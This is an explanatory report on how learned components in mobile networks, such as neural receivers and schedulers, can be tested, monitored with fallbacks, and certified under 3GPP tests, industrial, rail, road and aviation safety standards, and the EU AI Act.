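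A digital twin of one site can place a forklift in every possible position, which would be impractical on a working factory floor. But the simulator has to reproduce the conditions that cause the receiver to make errors. Gao and colleagues found that compression models trained on one simulator failed on channels from another, so a good result from one simulator may partly reflect its simplifications. Comparing simulated results with recordings from the site would give some assurance for ordinary conditions, but rare conditions are the least likely to be recorded.

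Rare-event sampling makes simulation much more efficient by producing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice and then correcting the estimated failure rate. Suppose that a deep blockage affects one message in 10,000 and that the receiver fails in 5 percent of blockages. The failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and an ordinary simulation would need about 20 million messages to produce 100 failures. If the simulator includes a blockage in half of all cases, it needs only about 4,000 messages. Each failure then gets a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5, or 1/5,000.

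The estimate is only as accurate as that weight. If blockages are really ten times as common as assumed, so are the failures they cause. The engineer must also know which conditions to make more common. A simulation with many blockages would not have uncovered the failure with three pilot symbols. Mechanical engineers can often rely on harsher tests, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that passing a harsher test usually doesn't show that software will pass an easier one.

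### Field trials in shadow mode

In a shadow-mode trial, the learned component runs alongside the conventional one on live signals, but its output only goes into a log. This tests the component under real conditions at many sites without endangering anyone. If 1,000 base stations ran a neural receiver this way for a month without a dangerous error, the 720,000 hours would support an upper bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour on the dangerous error rate, assuming that the sites were independent. That would be impressive evidence for a radio component, but the bound is still about 40 times the SIL 3 limit.

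Shadow mode suits receivers well, because two receivers can process the same signal without affecting each other. The correct data is usually available for comparison, since the conventional receiver or a retransmission normally recovers it. Engineers have to include the blocks that needed a retransmission, because those are the most difficult ones.

Testing against logs suits schedulers less well, because their decisions change what happens next. If the learned scheduler would have sent a message earlier, the queue would have been different from then on, in ways the log does not record. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with a car's safety monitor. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, that does not prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on the model used.

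Simeone and colleagues describe a conformal method that puts error bounds on such a reconstruction. It uses records from times when the other scheduler was in control and gives more weight to those that resemble the situation in question. A scheduler that has only run in shadow mode has no such records, so it eventually has to control real traffic, preferably traffic that can be lost without harm.

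### Formal verification

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only a sample. For example, an engineer might try to prove that noise below a certain level never changes a bit decoded by a neural receiver. Proving this for every pilot pattern the standard allows would require a list of those patterns, and making that list would probably have revealed the three-pilot failure.

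Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs. One is mistakes in the proofs, which they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. The more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. For example, a proof based on the usual channel equations would leave out some of the effects that neural receivers are meant to handle.

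Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small programs that solve well-understood problems. That description fits the timer that stops a robot when valid messages cease, but not a receiver with 1.23 million trained parameters.

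## Can monitors and fallback make up for an unreliable component?

A monitor and a fallback can make up for an unreliable component if the monitor detects the failure in time and the fallback still works in the conditions that caused it. Neither part has to be learned, so engineers can check both with established methods.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. The architecture has since spread to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller that often does little more than halt the machine, and a monitor that selects which controller runs.

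*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. In the hypothetical factory, the timer that stops the robot's arm when valid messages cease is already such a controller. It can't do any of the robot's work, but the worker's safety doesn't depend on that work.

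The backup also limits the complex controller's freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, work with the set of states from which a certified backup can recover. For example, if a remotely driven car can stop safely on its own sensors only from speeds up to 30 kilometres per hour, the monitor has to hold it to 30, even where a learned network forecast would allow 50. Jäger and colleagues widen the permitted range for mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation.

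Monitoring a radio receiver is harder than monitoring a robot. A robot's monitor can measure position and speed and compare them with fixed limits, but a receiver's monitor has to check whether the received bits are right without a copy of what the sender transmitted.

### Running two receivers side by side

Elnashar proposes a design called detect-and-rollback, which compares two receivers. A neural receiver and a conventional one each produce 16,224 log-likelihood ratios for every slot, and a detector decides which set goes to the error-correcting decoder. He tested two detectors.

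The bit-disagreement detector counts the bits for which the two receivers favour different values. If they differ on more than 5 percent of the bits (812 or more), it selects the conventional receiver. Otherwise it selects the neural one.

The confidence detector uses only the bits on which the two receivers disagree. Because the receivers' confidence values are on different scales, it divides the size of each ratio by that receiver's median size for the slot. It selects the neural receiver if that receiver's scaled value is higher on more than half of these bits.

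Two of Elnashar's 16 scenarios really test the detectors. The neural receiver fails silently in the one with three pilot symbols per slot, and the conventional receiver breaks down in the one with a Doppler shift of 500 Hz. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio at which each design lost 10 percent of its blocks.

| Design | Three pilot symbols | Doppler shift of 500 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional receiver | 6.4 dB | never reached 10% |
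| Neural receiver | never reached 10% | 12.4 dB |
| Both, with bit-disagreement detector | 6.4 dB | never reached 10% |
| Both, with confidence detector | partial failure | about 12.4 dB |

Each detector worked in one case and failed in the other. Disagreement between the receivers shows that one is wrong but not which one. Comparing their confidence identified the wrong receiver at 500 Hz, where the conventional receiver had lost track of the channel and its ratios were small. With three pilots, the neural receiver produced wrong outputs with high confidence, so the vote incorrectly favored it in some slots.

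None of the disagreement thresholds tested fully recovered both cases. With a limit of 1 or 5 percent, the design recovered the three-pilot case but not the 500 Hz case, and with 20 or 50 percent it recovered only the 500 Hz case. At 10 percent, it partly recovered both. The two failures produce similar amounts of disagreement for opposite reasons, so no setting can separate them. Combining the detectors didn't help either. Requiring both to accept the neural receiver gave the same results as bit disagreement alone, and requiring only one gave the same results as confidence alone.

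The successes and failures in the table differ less than they appear to. With three pilots, the bit-disagreement detector selected the conventional receiver in 84 to 100 percent of slots at 8 dB and above. The neural receiver lost every block at those signal strengths, so where the detector missed 16 percent of slots, the design must have lost at least 16 percent of its blocks. At 500 Hz and 18 dB, the detector wrongly chose the conventional receiver in 18 percent of slots. That receiver lost about 95 percent of its blocks, which implies that the design lost roughly 17 percent overall. The three-pilot case counts as a recovery because the score depends only on where the error rate crosses 10 percent.

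Elnashar recommends bit disagreement for safety-critical links, including safety messages between vehicles, and confidence for fast-moving links where capacity matters most. But a link between vehicles on a motorway is both safety-critical and fast-moving, so both recommendations could apply. He does say that the design protects against the neural receiver's failures only while the conventional receiver remains reliable.

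A written rule might have handled both scenarios better. The base station knows how many pilot symbols a slot contains, so it could restrict the neural receiver to settings from its training data. This rule would have excluded three pilots even if nobody knew the receiver failed there, and it would still have allowed 500 Hz. It can't detect an unfamiliar room or an unusual source of interference, so a detector would still be useful.

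### Why a small correction is not enough

Elnashar proves that a second model cannot repair a neural receiver's confident errors if each adjustment it makes to the receiver's output is strictly limited. An engineer might use such a model instead of switching receivers, because the limit means it could do little harm.

He limits the correction to ln 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to odds of four to one. Suppose the sender transmitted a 0 but the receiver's ratio is +2, which favours a 1 at odds of about 7 to 1. The largest permitted correction reduces the ratio to +0.61, which still favours a 1. The same is true of every wrong bit whose ratio is larger in magnitude than the limit. If p is the share of all bits that are wrong in this way, the error rate after any permitted correction is at least p.

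With three pilots, p stayed at about 7 percent, or roughly 1,100 bits per slot. A looser limit would let the correction flip those bits, but it could also flip correct ones. Rollback avoids this by discarding the neural output for the whole slot.

Another option is to decode the blocks from both receivers and use the network's own CRC to see which is valid. This should work in both difficult scenarios, since one receiver was good in each. Elnashar left it for future work because decoding twice takes longer. A wrong block would also have two chances to pass the CRC instead of one, but this is a minor drawback as long as the network leaves the separate safety CRC alone.

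### What the second receiver costs

Elnashar reports that the rollback layer adds less than 5 percent to the neural receiver's latency on a CPU and on a GPU, but his GPU measurements don't support this for the complete design.

| Step on the GPU | Neural receiver alone | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional channel estimation and demapping | – | 13.14 ms |
| Neural network | 24.10 ms | 24.10 ms |
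| Bit-disagreement detector | – | 0.18 ms |
| Error-correcting decoder | 8.54 ms | 8.54 ms |
| Total, as published | 32.64 ms | 45.95 ms |

The increase is 13.31 milliseconds, or 41 percent. On the GPU, the claim of less than 5 percent holds only for the detector, which takes under 1 percent as long as the neural network. Nearly all the extra time comes from the conventional receiver. On the CPU, the total rose from 81.23 to 85.06 milliseconds, which is within the claimed 5 percent, but mainly because the neural network was so slow there.

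Moving from CPU to GPU made the neural network three times as fast but made the conventional receiver take more than three times as long. This suggests that the relative overhead will change as neural receivers get faster, although Elnashar expects it to stay the same. The published total is also the sum of the two receivers' times, which assumes that they run one after the other. If they ran at the same time on separate hardware, the total would be about 32.8 milliseconds and the added latency would be negligible, but the operator would have to pay for a second processor.

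Both totals are far too long for live use. A slot in this test lasts 1 millisecond, but the neural receiver took almost 33 milliseconds to process one, and the version with rollback took 46. Starting on each slot before finishing the last would raise the output to one slot every 24 milliseconds, which is still 24 times too slow. The conventional receiver also needed 12.81 milliseconds on the CPU and 21.68 on the GPU, yet commercial base stations run such receivers in real time, which suggests that research software causes much of the delay. Elnashar expects specialised hardware and leaner code to make the receiver fast enough but hasn't tested either.

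### How mobile standards manage models

Elnashar's detector makes a new decision for every slot. 3GPP's mobile standards manage models more slowly, through messages between the device and the base station. The main operations are activation, which turns on an AI function; monitoring, which compares its output with measurements; switching, which replaces one model with another; and fallback, which returns to a non-AI method.

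A phone or robot modem may hold several models for the same function, each trained for different conditions. According to Ericsson's *How we’re solving the standardization challenges of tomorrow’s AI-driven networks*, the device monitors and chooses among these models, while the base station turns the whole function on or off. The device also has to report whether any of its models suits the current cell, since a model trained on a neighbouring cell's beams may work badly there. 3GPP's rules also require it to report if this changes later.

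For channel prediction, Release 19 of the standards supports only models in the device. 3GPP's studies considered three modes of monitoring them:

| What the device sends | Who scores the prediction |
|---|---|
| A verdict, such as whether the score fell below a threshold | The device |
| Its prediction and the channel it later measured | The base station |
| The scores themselves | The device |

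In all three, the base station decides whether to fall back. 3GPP's *Session notes for 8.1 Maintenance on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) set out the reporting of scores in detail. The score measures how closely the antenna weights chosen for the predicted channel, ŵ, match those for the measured one, w:

S = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖²‖w‖²)

The score is 1 if the two vectors being compared point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The device calculates one score for its prediction and another for the last measurement available when it made the prediction. This lets the base station check whether the AI did better than assuming that the channel had not changed. Each score takes 4 bits, so a report for one data stream needs 8 bits. The resolution is coarse, because scores above 0.3 are reported in steps of 0.05 and all lower scores share a single value.

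The comparison is valuable because a weak signal can lower the accuracy of a model that is working properly, as Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*. A score can also rise when a model is no longer the best one for its environment. In their simulation, a model for compressing channel reports moved from the small-cell environment it was trained on to a large-cell one. Its score could rise because the new channel was simpler, yet switching to a model trained for large cells improved the score by about another 10 percent. A monitor that only detected falling scores would have missed the change in environment. Huang and colleagues recommend also comparing the model's inputs with its training data.

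Monitoring also takes radio capacity. To check a prediction, the device has to measure the real channel, and one reason for predicting the channel is to avoid such measurements.

### What was finished by late 2026

3GPP completed the core Release 19 work on AI for the air interface in 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, but work on performance and device testing was due to continue through 2026. 3GPP was still correcting parts of the Release 19 text in February 2026. Release 20 adds models split between the device and the base station, and that work runs into 2027.

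None of this covers neural receivers, so a manufacturer that puts one in a base station has to design its own monitor and fallback.

The standards also don't specify how quickly a fallback must happen. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, reviewed the plans for both releases and found no limit on the time between detecting a problem and the correction taking effect. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) lists latency requirements for monitoring, switching and fallback only as something that "can be considered". It does require devices to keep meeting the existing requirements for conventional radio procedures while AI is running.

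### When the correction comes too late

Kumar simulated the effects of such delays. In each run, a trained controller took over a small model of a radio cell just as conditions changed. He tested 150 controllers of varying quality, each with 20 patterns of random noise, and measured how far performance fell short of the service target over time.

He compared two kinds of correction. Threshold rollback returns to the previous controller once performance falls below a set threshold. Blending mixes the outputs of the old and new controllers, and reduces the new one's share when the system becomes less stable.

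| Extra delay before the correction takes effect | Shortfall with threshold rollback | Shortfall with blending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 control steps | 46.3 | 35.0 |
| 40 control steps | not given | 44.4 |

Without any correction, the shortfall was 47.0, so immediate rollback removed more than half of it, while rollback five steps late removed less than 2 percent. Kumar's steps don't correspond to any number of milliseconds, so the simulation can't set a limit on delay for a real network. It does show that a fallback that works perfectly can still be almost useless if it comes too late.

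In the factory, the survival time sets the limit. The robot stops after three consecutive losses, so the network has about 20 milliseconds after the first loss to detect the fault, decide and switch. Huang and colleagues put the usual interval between channel reports at 40 to 160 milliseconds. If monitoring reports came at the same rate, the robot would often stop before the base station received even one, and a careful operator would want to see several poor scores before acting.

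Monitoring at this speed is still useful against gradual problems, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the factory rearranges its machines. A poor prediction also weakens the link before breaking it, which gives the base station some warning. But detecting a receiver that suddenly fails on every slot requires a monitor close to the receiver that checks each slot.

A slow command can also leave the two halves of a model mismatched. If the device changes its encoder before the base station changes its decoder, the decoder receives data it was not trained to decode. Kumar proposes that both halves either switch together or enter an agreed recovery state.

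Kumar also suggests preparing the alternatives in advance, so that a very short command can select one. 5G already does this to move a phone quickly between cells. However, the low-level messages that would carry such a command have no protection against tampering in current 5G, and an attacker who blocked the command could keep a bad model running. Even without an attacker, the link that carries the command may itself be failing. Kumar therefore argues that every device and base station should be able to fall back by itself when a timer runs out, much as the robot stops without needing permission.

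### What a fallback needs

A simple calculation shows how much a fallback can contribute. If a component fails λ times an hour, the monitor detects a share c of the failures in time, and the backup works in a share a of those cases, the rate of failures that still get through is

λ(1 − c·a)

The 50-millisecond receiver failure stopped the robot once every 100 hours, or about every 4 days. With a monitor that detects 90 percent of failures in time and a backup that works 99 percent of the time, the robot would stop about once every 38 days. A perfect backup would extend this only to about 42 days. The monitor would still miss one failure in ten, so money would be better spent on improving detection than on improving the backup.

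A sensitive monitor will also raise false alarms. These do little harm when the backup performs as well as the component it replaces. In the ten scenarios where Elnashar's two receivers performed equally well, the bit-disagreement detector rejected the neural receiver in 6 to 24 percent of slots with no loss of performance. But if the fallback is an emergency stop, every false alarm halts production. Huang and colleagues suggest requiring a clear margin before each switch to keep the system from jumping back and forth between models, though a wider margin also delays detection.

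The backup must not fail for the same reason as the component it replaces. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A conventional receiver is a good backup to a learned one by this standard. At least one of the two met the 10 percent target in each of Elnashar's 16 scenarios. However, they share an antenna, a decoder and a radio channel, so a strong jammer would defeat both. The monitor also needs some independence from the component it checks. In Release 19, the device that predicts the channel may also calculate the score for its prediction, so a fault in its measurements could corrupt both the prediction and the score.

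Operators can easily overlook the capacity that fallback requires because the shortage appears only when many sites fall back together. If learned scheduling lets a network carry 10 percent more data and the operator fills that space with traffic, a return to conventional scheduling leaves the network about 9 percent short of the capacity it needs. Channel reports could grow much more, to between 1.4 and 3.3 times their compressed size if learned compression had cut them by 30 to 70 percent. An operator can protect safety messages by reserving enough capacity to carry them by conventional methods, and let video and downloads absorb the shortage.

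Finally, engineers have to test the backup regularly, because a fault in idle equipment can stay hidden until the equipment is needed. If such faults arise about once in 10,000 hours and engineers find and repair them at each test, a backup tested once a year will be out of order about a third of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for one tested every day. During the Optus outage, some phones failed to switch to another network for emergency calls, which is the kind of fault that regular tests can find.

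Elnashar's conventional receiver is in constant use because it processes every slot. A fallback in a phone or robot modem may go unused for months while the manufacturer updates the software around it. In 2024, 3GPP discussed several options, including a rule that every device must always contain at least one fallback that has passed conformance testing. An operator could go further and switch each link to its fallback for a few minutes a week, at a time when a stop would do no harm.

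## What do safety standards and the law require?

Safety standards and laws mostly regulate the machine that acts on a message, not the network that carries it. As of the end of 2026, an operator can therefore deploy a neural receiver or a learned scheduler without a safety certificate, and the EU's AI Act would probably not class either as high-risk. Stricter rules apply to a component that performs a safety function itself, but much of the guidance on how a trained model could meet them is still in draft.

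### A radio test is not a safety certificate

Conformance tests check that a phone, modem or base station follows the 3GPP standards, works with other makers' equipment and reaches a minimum performance. A laboratory sends the device a signal over a prescribed radio channel and compares the result with a limit. The tests don't examine how the receiver works internally, so a neural receiver takes the same tests as a conventional one. Many of the base-station tests require 70 percent of the maximum throughput at a given signal strength, so a base station can lose 30 percent of the data and still pass.

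Functional safety certification starts from what could hurt someone. For the hypothetical stop panel, an assessor would start with the danger that the arm hits the worker and check how the developers derived the stop function from it. The assessor would then examine how the developers wrote and reviewed the software, and what the robot does when each part fails. If the robot stops in time without the link, the link's speed hardly matters to this assessment.

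Neither kind of approval can replace the other. A panel with a SIL 3 certificate might fail to connect to the factory's network. If the conformance tests used only one or two pilot symbols per slot, a receiver like the one Elnashar tested could pass them all and still lose every block sent with three.

### What 3GPP tests in learned radio features

The 3GPP working group that sets performance limits has been writing tests for the learned features in Release 19. For channel prediction, Qualcomm's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026), a draft record of agreements from a February meeting, sets a limit of γ = 2.2. In 3GPP's existing tests of channel reports,

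γ = throughput using the device's reports / throughput using random antenna weights

so a predictor passes if following its reports gives at least 2.2 times the throughput of guessing. That rules out a useless predictor, but it doesn't show how often a good one fails badly.

The group also wanted to know whether a predictor works in unfamiliar conditions, but in October 2025 it had not decided how to measure this, according to Qualcomm's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2025). By February it had added a second channel model, with echoes spread over 300 nanoseconds and a Doppler shift of 20 Hz. At a carrier frequency of 3.5 GHz, that shift corresponds to about 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking speed. Testing on two channel models is better than testing on one, but both belong to the same family of simulated channels, and Gao and colleagues' compression models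 failed on channels from a different simulator.

| Learned feature | What the tests check | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Channel prediction | Throughput compared with random weights | Speed and accuracy of monitoring |
| Beam prediction | Limits unsettled in February 2026 | Predictions of future beams |
| Positioning by the device | Delay of the position report | Accuracy of the position |
| Compressed channel reports (Release 20) | No limits yet in May 2026 | Not yet decided |

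The positioning test is the oddest of these, because a device that promptly reported the wrong position would pass. In Qualcomm's *Rel-19 AI/ML ad-hoc meeting minutes* (2026), a Qualcomm delegate points out that "we are not testing accuracy", and an Ericsson delegate agrees that they are testing only delay.

Beam prediction is harder to test because the laboratory has to imitate a whole street or room. The planned chamber has four antennas around the device. The device measures 8 beams and predicts the best of 32, and it passes if the true strength of the beam it picks is within x decibels of the strongest beam. In February the companies had not agreed on x, and several warned that a large value would make the requirement very loose. Apple's delegate doubted that the simplified channel would be random enough to support any accuracy requirement. The only company to compare the simplified channel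 with the original found that devices could do better in the test than in the field, but considered the difference acceptable.

The encoder and decoder in Release 20's split compression models may come from different companies, so 3GPP is designing a reference version of each for the companies to test against. Ericsson's *NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), a draft from May, leaves the size of the decoder, the performance requirements and how to handle unfamiliar conditions for later meetings. It proposes using 90 percent of a shared simulated dataset for training and validation, and 10 percent for testing. Because the test data is also simulated, the results won't show whether a model works on real channels.

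### Nokia's case for new tests

The equipment maker Nokia argued for much more than this. *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*, written by three of its standards specialists before Release 19 was complete, contends that 3GPP designed its test methods for algorithms that behave predictably, so a learned feature could pass them and still work poorly in the field.

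Nokia's specialists wanted 3GPP to state how much worse a model may perform in conditions unlike its training data. They also wanted limits on how long a device may take to notice a failing model and switch to another method. For models that change after sale, they considered thorough testing of every update before release "an almost impossible task". They proposed instead a check inside the device that allows only verified models to run. They also called for up to 64 beams in the test chamber.

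3GPP adopted little of this in Release 19. The October 2025 draft sets no limit on monitoring delay for channel prediction and includes no activation requirement. The February draft rules out an accuracy metric for monitoring. The beam test uses 32 beams. Nokia's specialists had expected no major changes before 6G.

Nokia has a commercial interest here, since it sells network equipment and many of the tests it proposes would burden the makers of phones and modems. But its argument for a time limit on fallback is technically sound, because a late rollback did almost no good in Kumar's simulation. Meeting all of Nokia's proposals would show that a device performs well under more conditions, but not that a failure is harmless.

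### What each sector asks of the network

Industrial safety standards require very little of the network. Under IEC 61508, a designer can either develop the whole communication channel to the standard or treat it as a black channel.

Railways take a similar approach in EN 50159, which sorts networks into three categories. The safest is a closed network whose equipment and users are all known. The second may contain unknown equipment but keeps outsiders away. The third is open to outsiders and includes public mobile networks. For these, the designer has to add cryptographic protection to the usual defences against loss, delay, repetition and corruption. These requirements are the same if the base station contains a neural receiver.

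ISO 26262 covers the electronics inside road vehicles, so a public mobile network is outside its scope. The carmaker has to show that the vehicle stays safe whatever the network delivers. This is hard to show for remote driving, where stopping may itself be dangerous.

Aviation does set requirements for the communication service. Under RCP 240, an international specification for messages between controllers and pilots over oceans, 99.9 percent of exchanges must finish within 240 seconds. A learned component in such a link would have to help meet that requirement. However, 240 seconds leaves far more time for retransmission than a robot has. A separate document, DO-278A, covers assurance for software in ground communication systems.

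### What each sector asks of a learned component

For industry, the main published guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It also grades AI by how closely it is involved in the safety function. The factory's neural receiver would get the lowest grade, D, if the black channel fully separates it from the stop function, and a C if it could still affect that function indirectly. A forecast that sets the maximum speed of a remotely driven car would get an A because it would be inside the safety function.

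TR 5469 is a technical report, which offers information but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot certify a product against it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC reports that it registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024 and that the comment period on the draft examples closed in April 2026. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part keeps the three uses of AI from TR 5469.

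The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upward, and does the same for software that reconfigures itself while running. A developer may still use either technique with a justification that the assessor accepts, but the rating would be a serious obstacle for an AI network manager inside a safety function.

Road vehicle standards separate types of failure most clearly. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Elnashar's receiver failed with three pilot symbols although no part was broken, so its failure is closer to the kind ISO 21448 covers. That standard requires developers to search for conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the number that remain unknown. ISO/PAS 8800 applies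 both ideas to AI and adds requirements for data, training and the safety argument.

Railway software falls under EN 50716, which in 2023 replaced separate standards for signalling and rolling stock. Its core requirements assume conventional software. They would apply to a model that decided how far a train may travel, but not to a receiver in the radio network that carries the decision.

Aviation grades airborne software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe. The standard DO-178C, published in 2011, sets more objectives for the higher levels. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, has been writing a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and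 EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

The ED-324 draft may not be enough for learned schedulers, which engineers often train by trial and error (reinforcement learning). EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study of what it lacks for that method, with a target date of June 2027.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a further proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that run without a person present (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in August.

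In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should meet a standard that fits the risk if people rely on the outputs without such a check. The black channel approach rests on much the same reasoning.

A buyer can write a published standard into a contract, while a draft may still change:

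| Sector | Document | Edition or status |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | IEC 61508 | 2010 edition |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft |
| Road | ISO 26262 | 2018 edition |
| Road | ISO 21448 | 2022 edition |
| Road | ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 |
| Rail | EN 50159 | 2010 edition, amended in 2020 |
| Rail | EN 50716 | 2023 edition |
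| Aviation | DO-178C | 2011 edition |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | Consultation draft, 2025; publication planned for June 2026 |
| Aviation | EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, November 2025 |
| Aviation | EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Consultation draft, June 2026 |

### Why trained weights do not fit the usual evidence

Certification of conventional software depends on traceable requirements, code coverage and a fixed configuration. Each of these becomes less useful when the software's behaviour comes from trained weights.

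**Traceable requirements.** The robot might be required to stop if no valid message arrives within 30 milliseconds. An assessor can trace this requirement to the lines of code that run the timer, and then to the tests of those lines. The assessor can also start from the code and check which requirement each line serves. A line that serves none may be a mistake or a hidden function.

A neural receiver has no weight, or group of weights, that corresponds to a requirement such as "decode slots with three pilot symbols". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast functions inferred from data with functions hard-coded from requirements. EASA warns that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

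The closest substitute is to trace each requirement to the training and test data. EASA asks for evidence that the data are representative because it regards a model's behaviour as inseparable from its data and training. This could be quite effective. An assessor who compared the training data for Elnashar's receiver with the pilot settings that 5G allows would have found the gap without running any tests.

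But this method finds gaps only in conditions that someone has listed. An assessor could easily have approved Jiang and Gu's training traffic without realising that vehicle spacing mattered.

Code coverage measures how much of a program its tests have exercised. At level A, DO-178C requires a strict form, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the robot accepts a message only if the CRC matches, the monitoring number is right and the timer has not run out. Four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a single condition fails, a different one each time.

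The software that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, and the network's behavior depends largely on its learned weights. Processing a single slot can execute almost every line of code, so Elnashar's receiver could reach nearly complete code coverage in testing and still fail on every slot with three pilots.

Testers could instead treat each artificial neuron as a decision that is either on or off. A network with 1,000 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰¹), too many to test. Checking that each neuron switches on at least once is easy but shows little, because a single neuron does not correspond to any requirement.

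A certificate applies to one fixed version of the software on stated hardware. Retraining creates a new version, and the earlier tests may no longer apply to it.

Mobile networks are moving towards more frequent changes. Huang and colleagues describe updates of a few kilobytes that adjust part of a channel predictor while a device is in service. If an operator tuned a receiver separately for each of 1,000 sites every month, it would create 12,000 versions a year, too many to examine individually in any current safety assessment.

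The same weights may behave differently on different hardware because chips round numbers differently. In the May 2026 draft, Ericsson asks whether 3GPP needs to specify the rounding in its reference model so that test equipment from different companies gives the same results. A safety assessor would also need the rounding specified, because a weight file alone would not fully define the product.

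Freezing the weights solves the problem of updates, but the receiver then cannot adapt when a factory moves its machines. Keeping the learned component outside the safety function is simpler and avoids all three obstacles. TR 5469 allows this through the use of conventional protection around AI. The assessor can then apply the usual methods to the timer and the message checks.

### When the EU AI Act applies

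The AI Act places its heaviest duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and provide for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the technical standards were not ready, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on July 24.

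| Start date | Systems covered | Example in communications |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III | A safety component of critical digital infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I | A safety component of radio equipment |

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main product route. Instead, the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The robot's AI safety components will therefore come under machinery law. Vehicles, trains and aircraft already had a similar arrangement, in which each sector's own laws incorporate the Act's requirements.

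Under a further exemption, a supplier that put at least one unit of a model on the market before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The recital explaining this exemption gives no rule for retraining. A supplier could argue that retraining leaves the design unchanged, although new weights may change the system's behaviour more than many code edits would.

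### Would a neural receiver be high-risk?

The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), which is not binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Under the draft, AI in digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component and its intended user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has formally identified as essential. The list of essential services includes public communication networks, so a large mobile operator could be a critical entity. The factory's private 5G network does not appear to qualify as a public network.

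A neural receiver would probably fail the second condition. The Commission looks for AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or damage. It excludes AI that only improves performance, and AI that acts as a "mere conduit" by passing on data without controlling its content or destination. The Omnibus similarly excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation. 3GPP's stated objective for its learned radio features is to improve network performance and user experience, which fits that exclusion closely.

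This result depends partly on how the supplier describes the product. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the supplier determines that purpose. A company that sold a receiver to prevent accidents with remotely driven cars would have a weaker case for exclusion than one that sold the same receiver to speed up downloads. The Commission also considers backup protection, so a receiver is less likely to be classified as high-risk if the machine that uses it can stop safely without the link.

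### Would a network-management agent be high-risk?

Most network-management agents would also fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission's examples of AI that is not high-risk include systems that optimise a network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as a "narrow gateway".

| AI system | Likely treatment under the draft |
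|---|---|
| Neural receiver or learned scheduler | Not high-risk |
| Agent that balances load or saves energy | Not high-risk |
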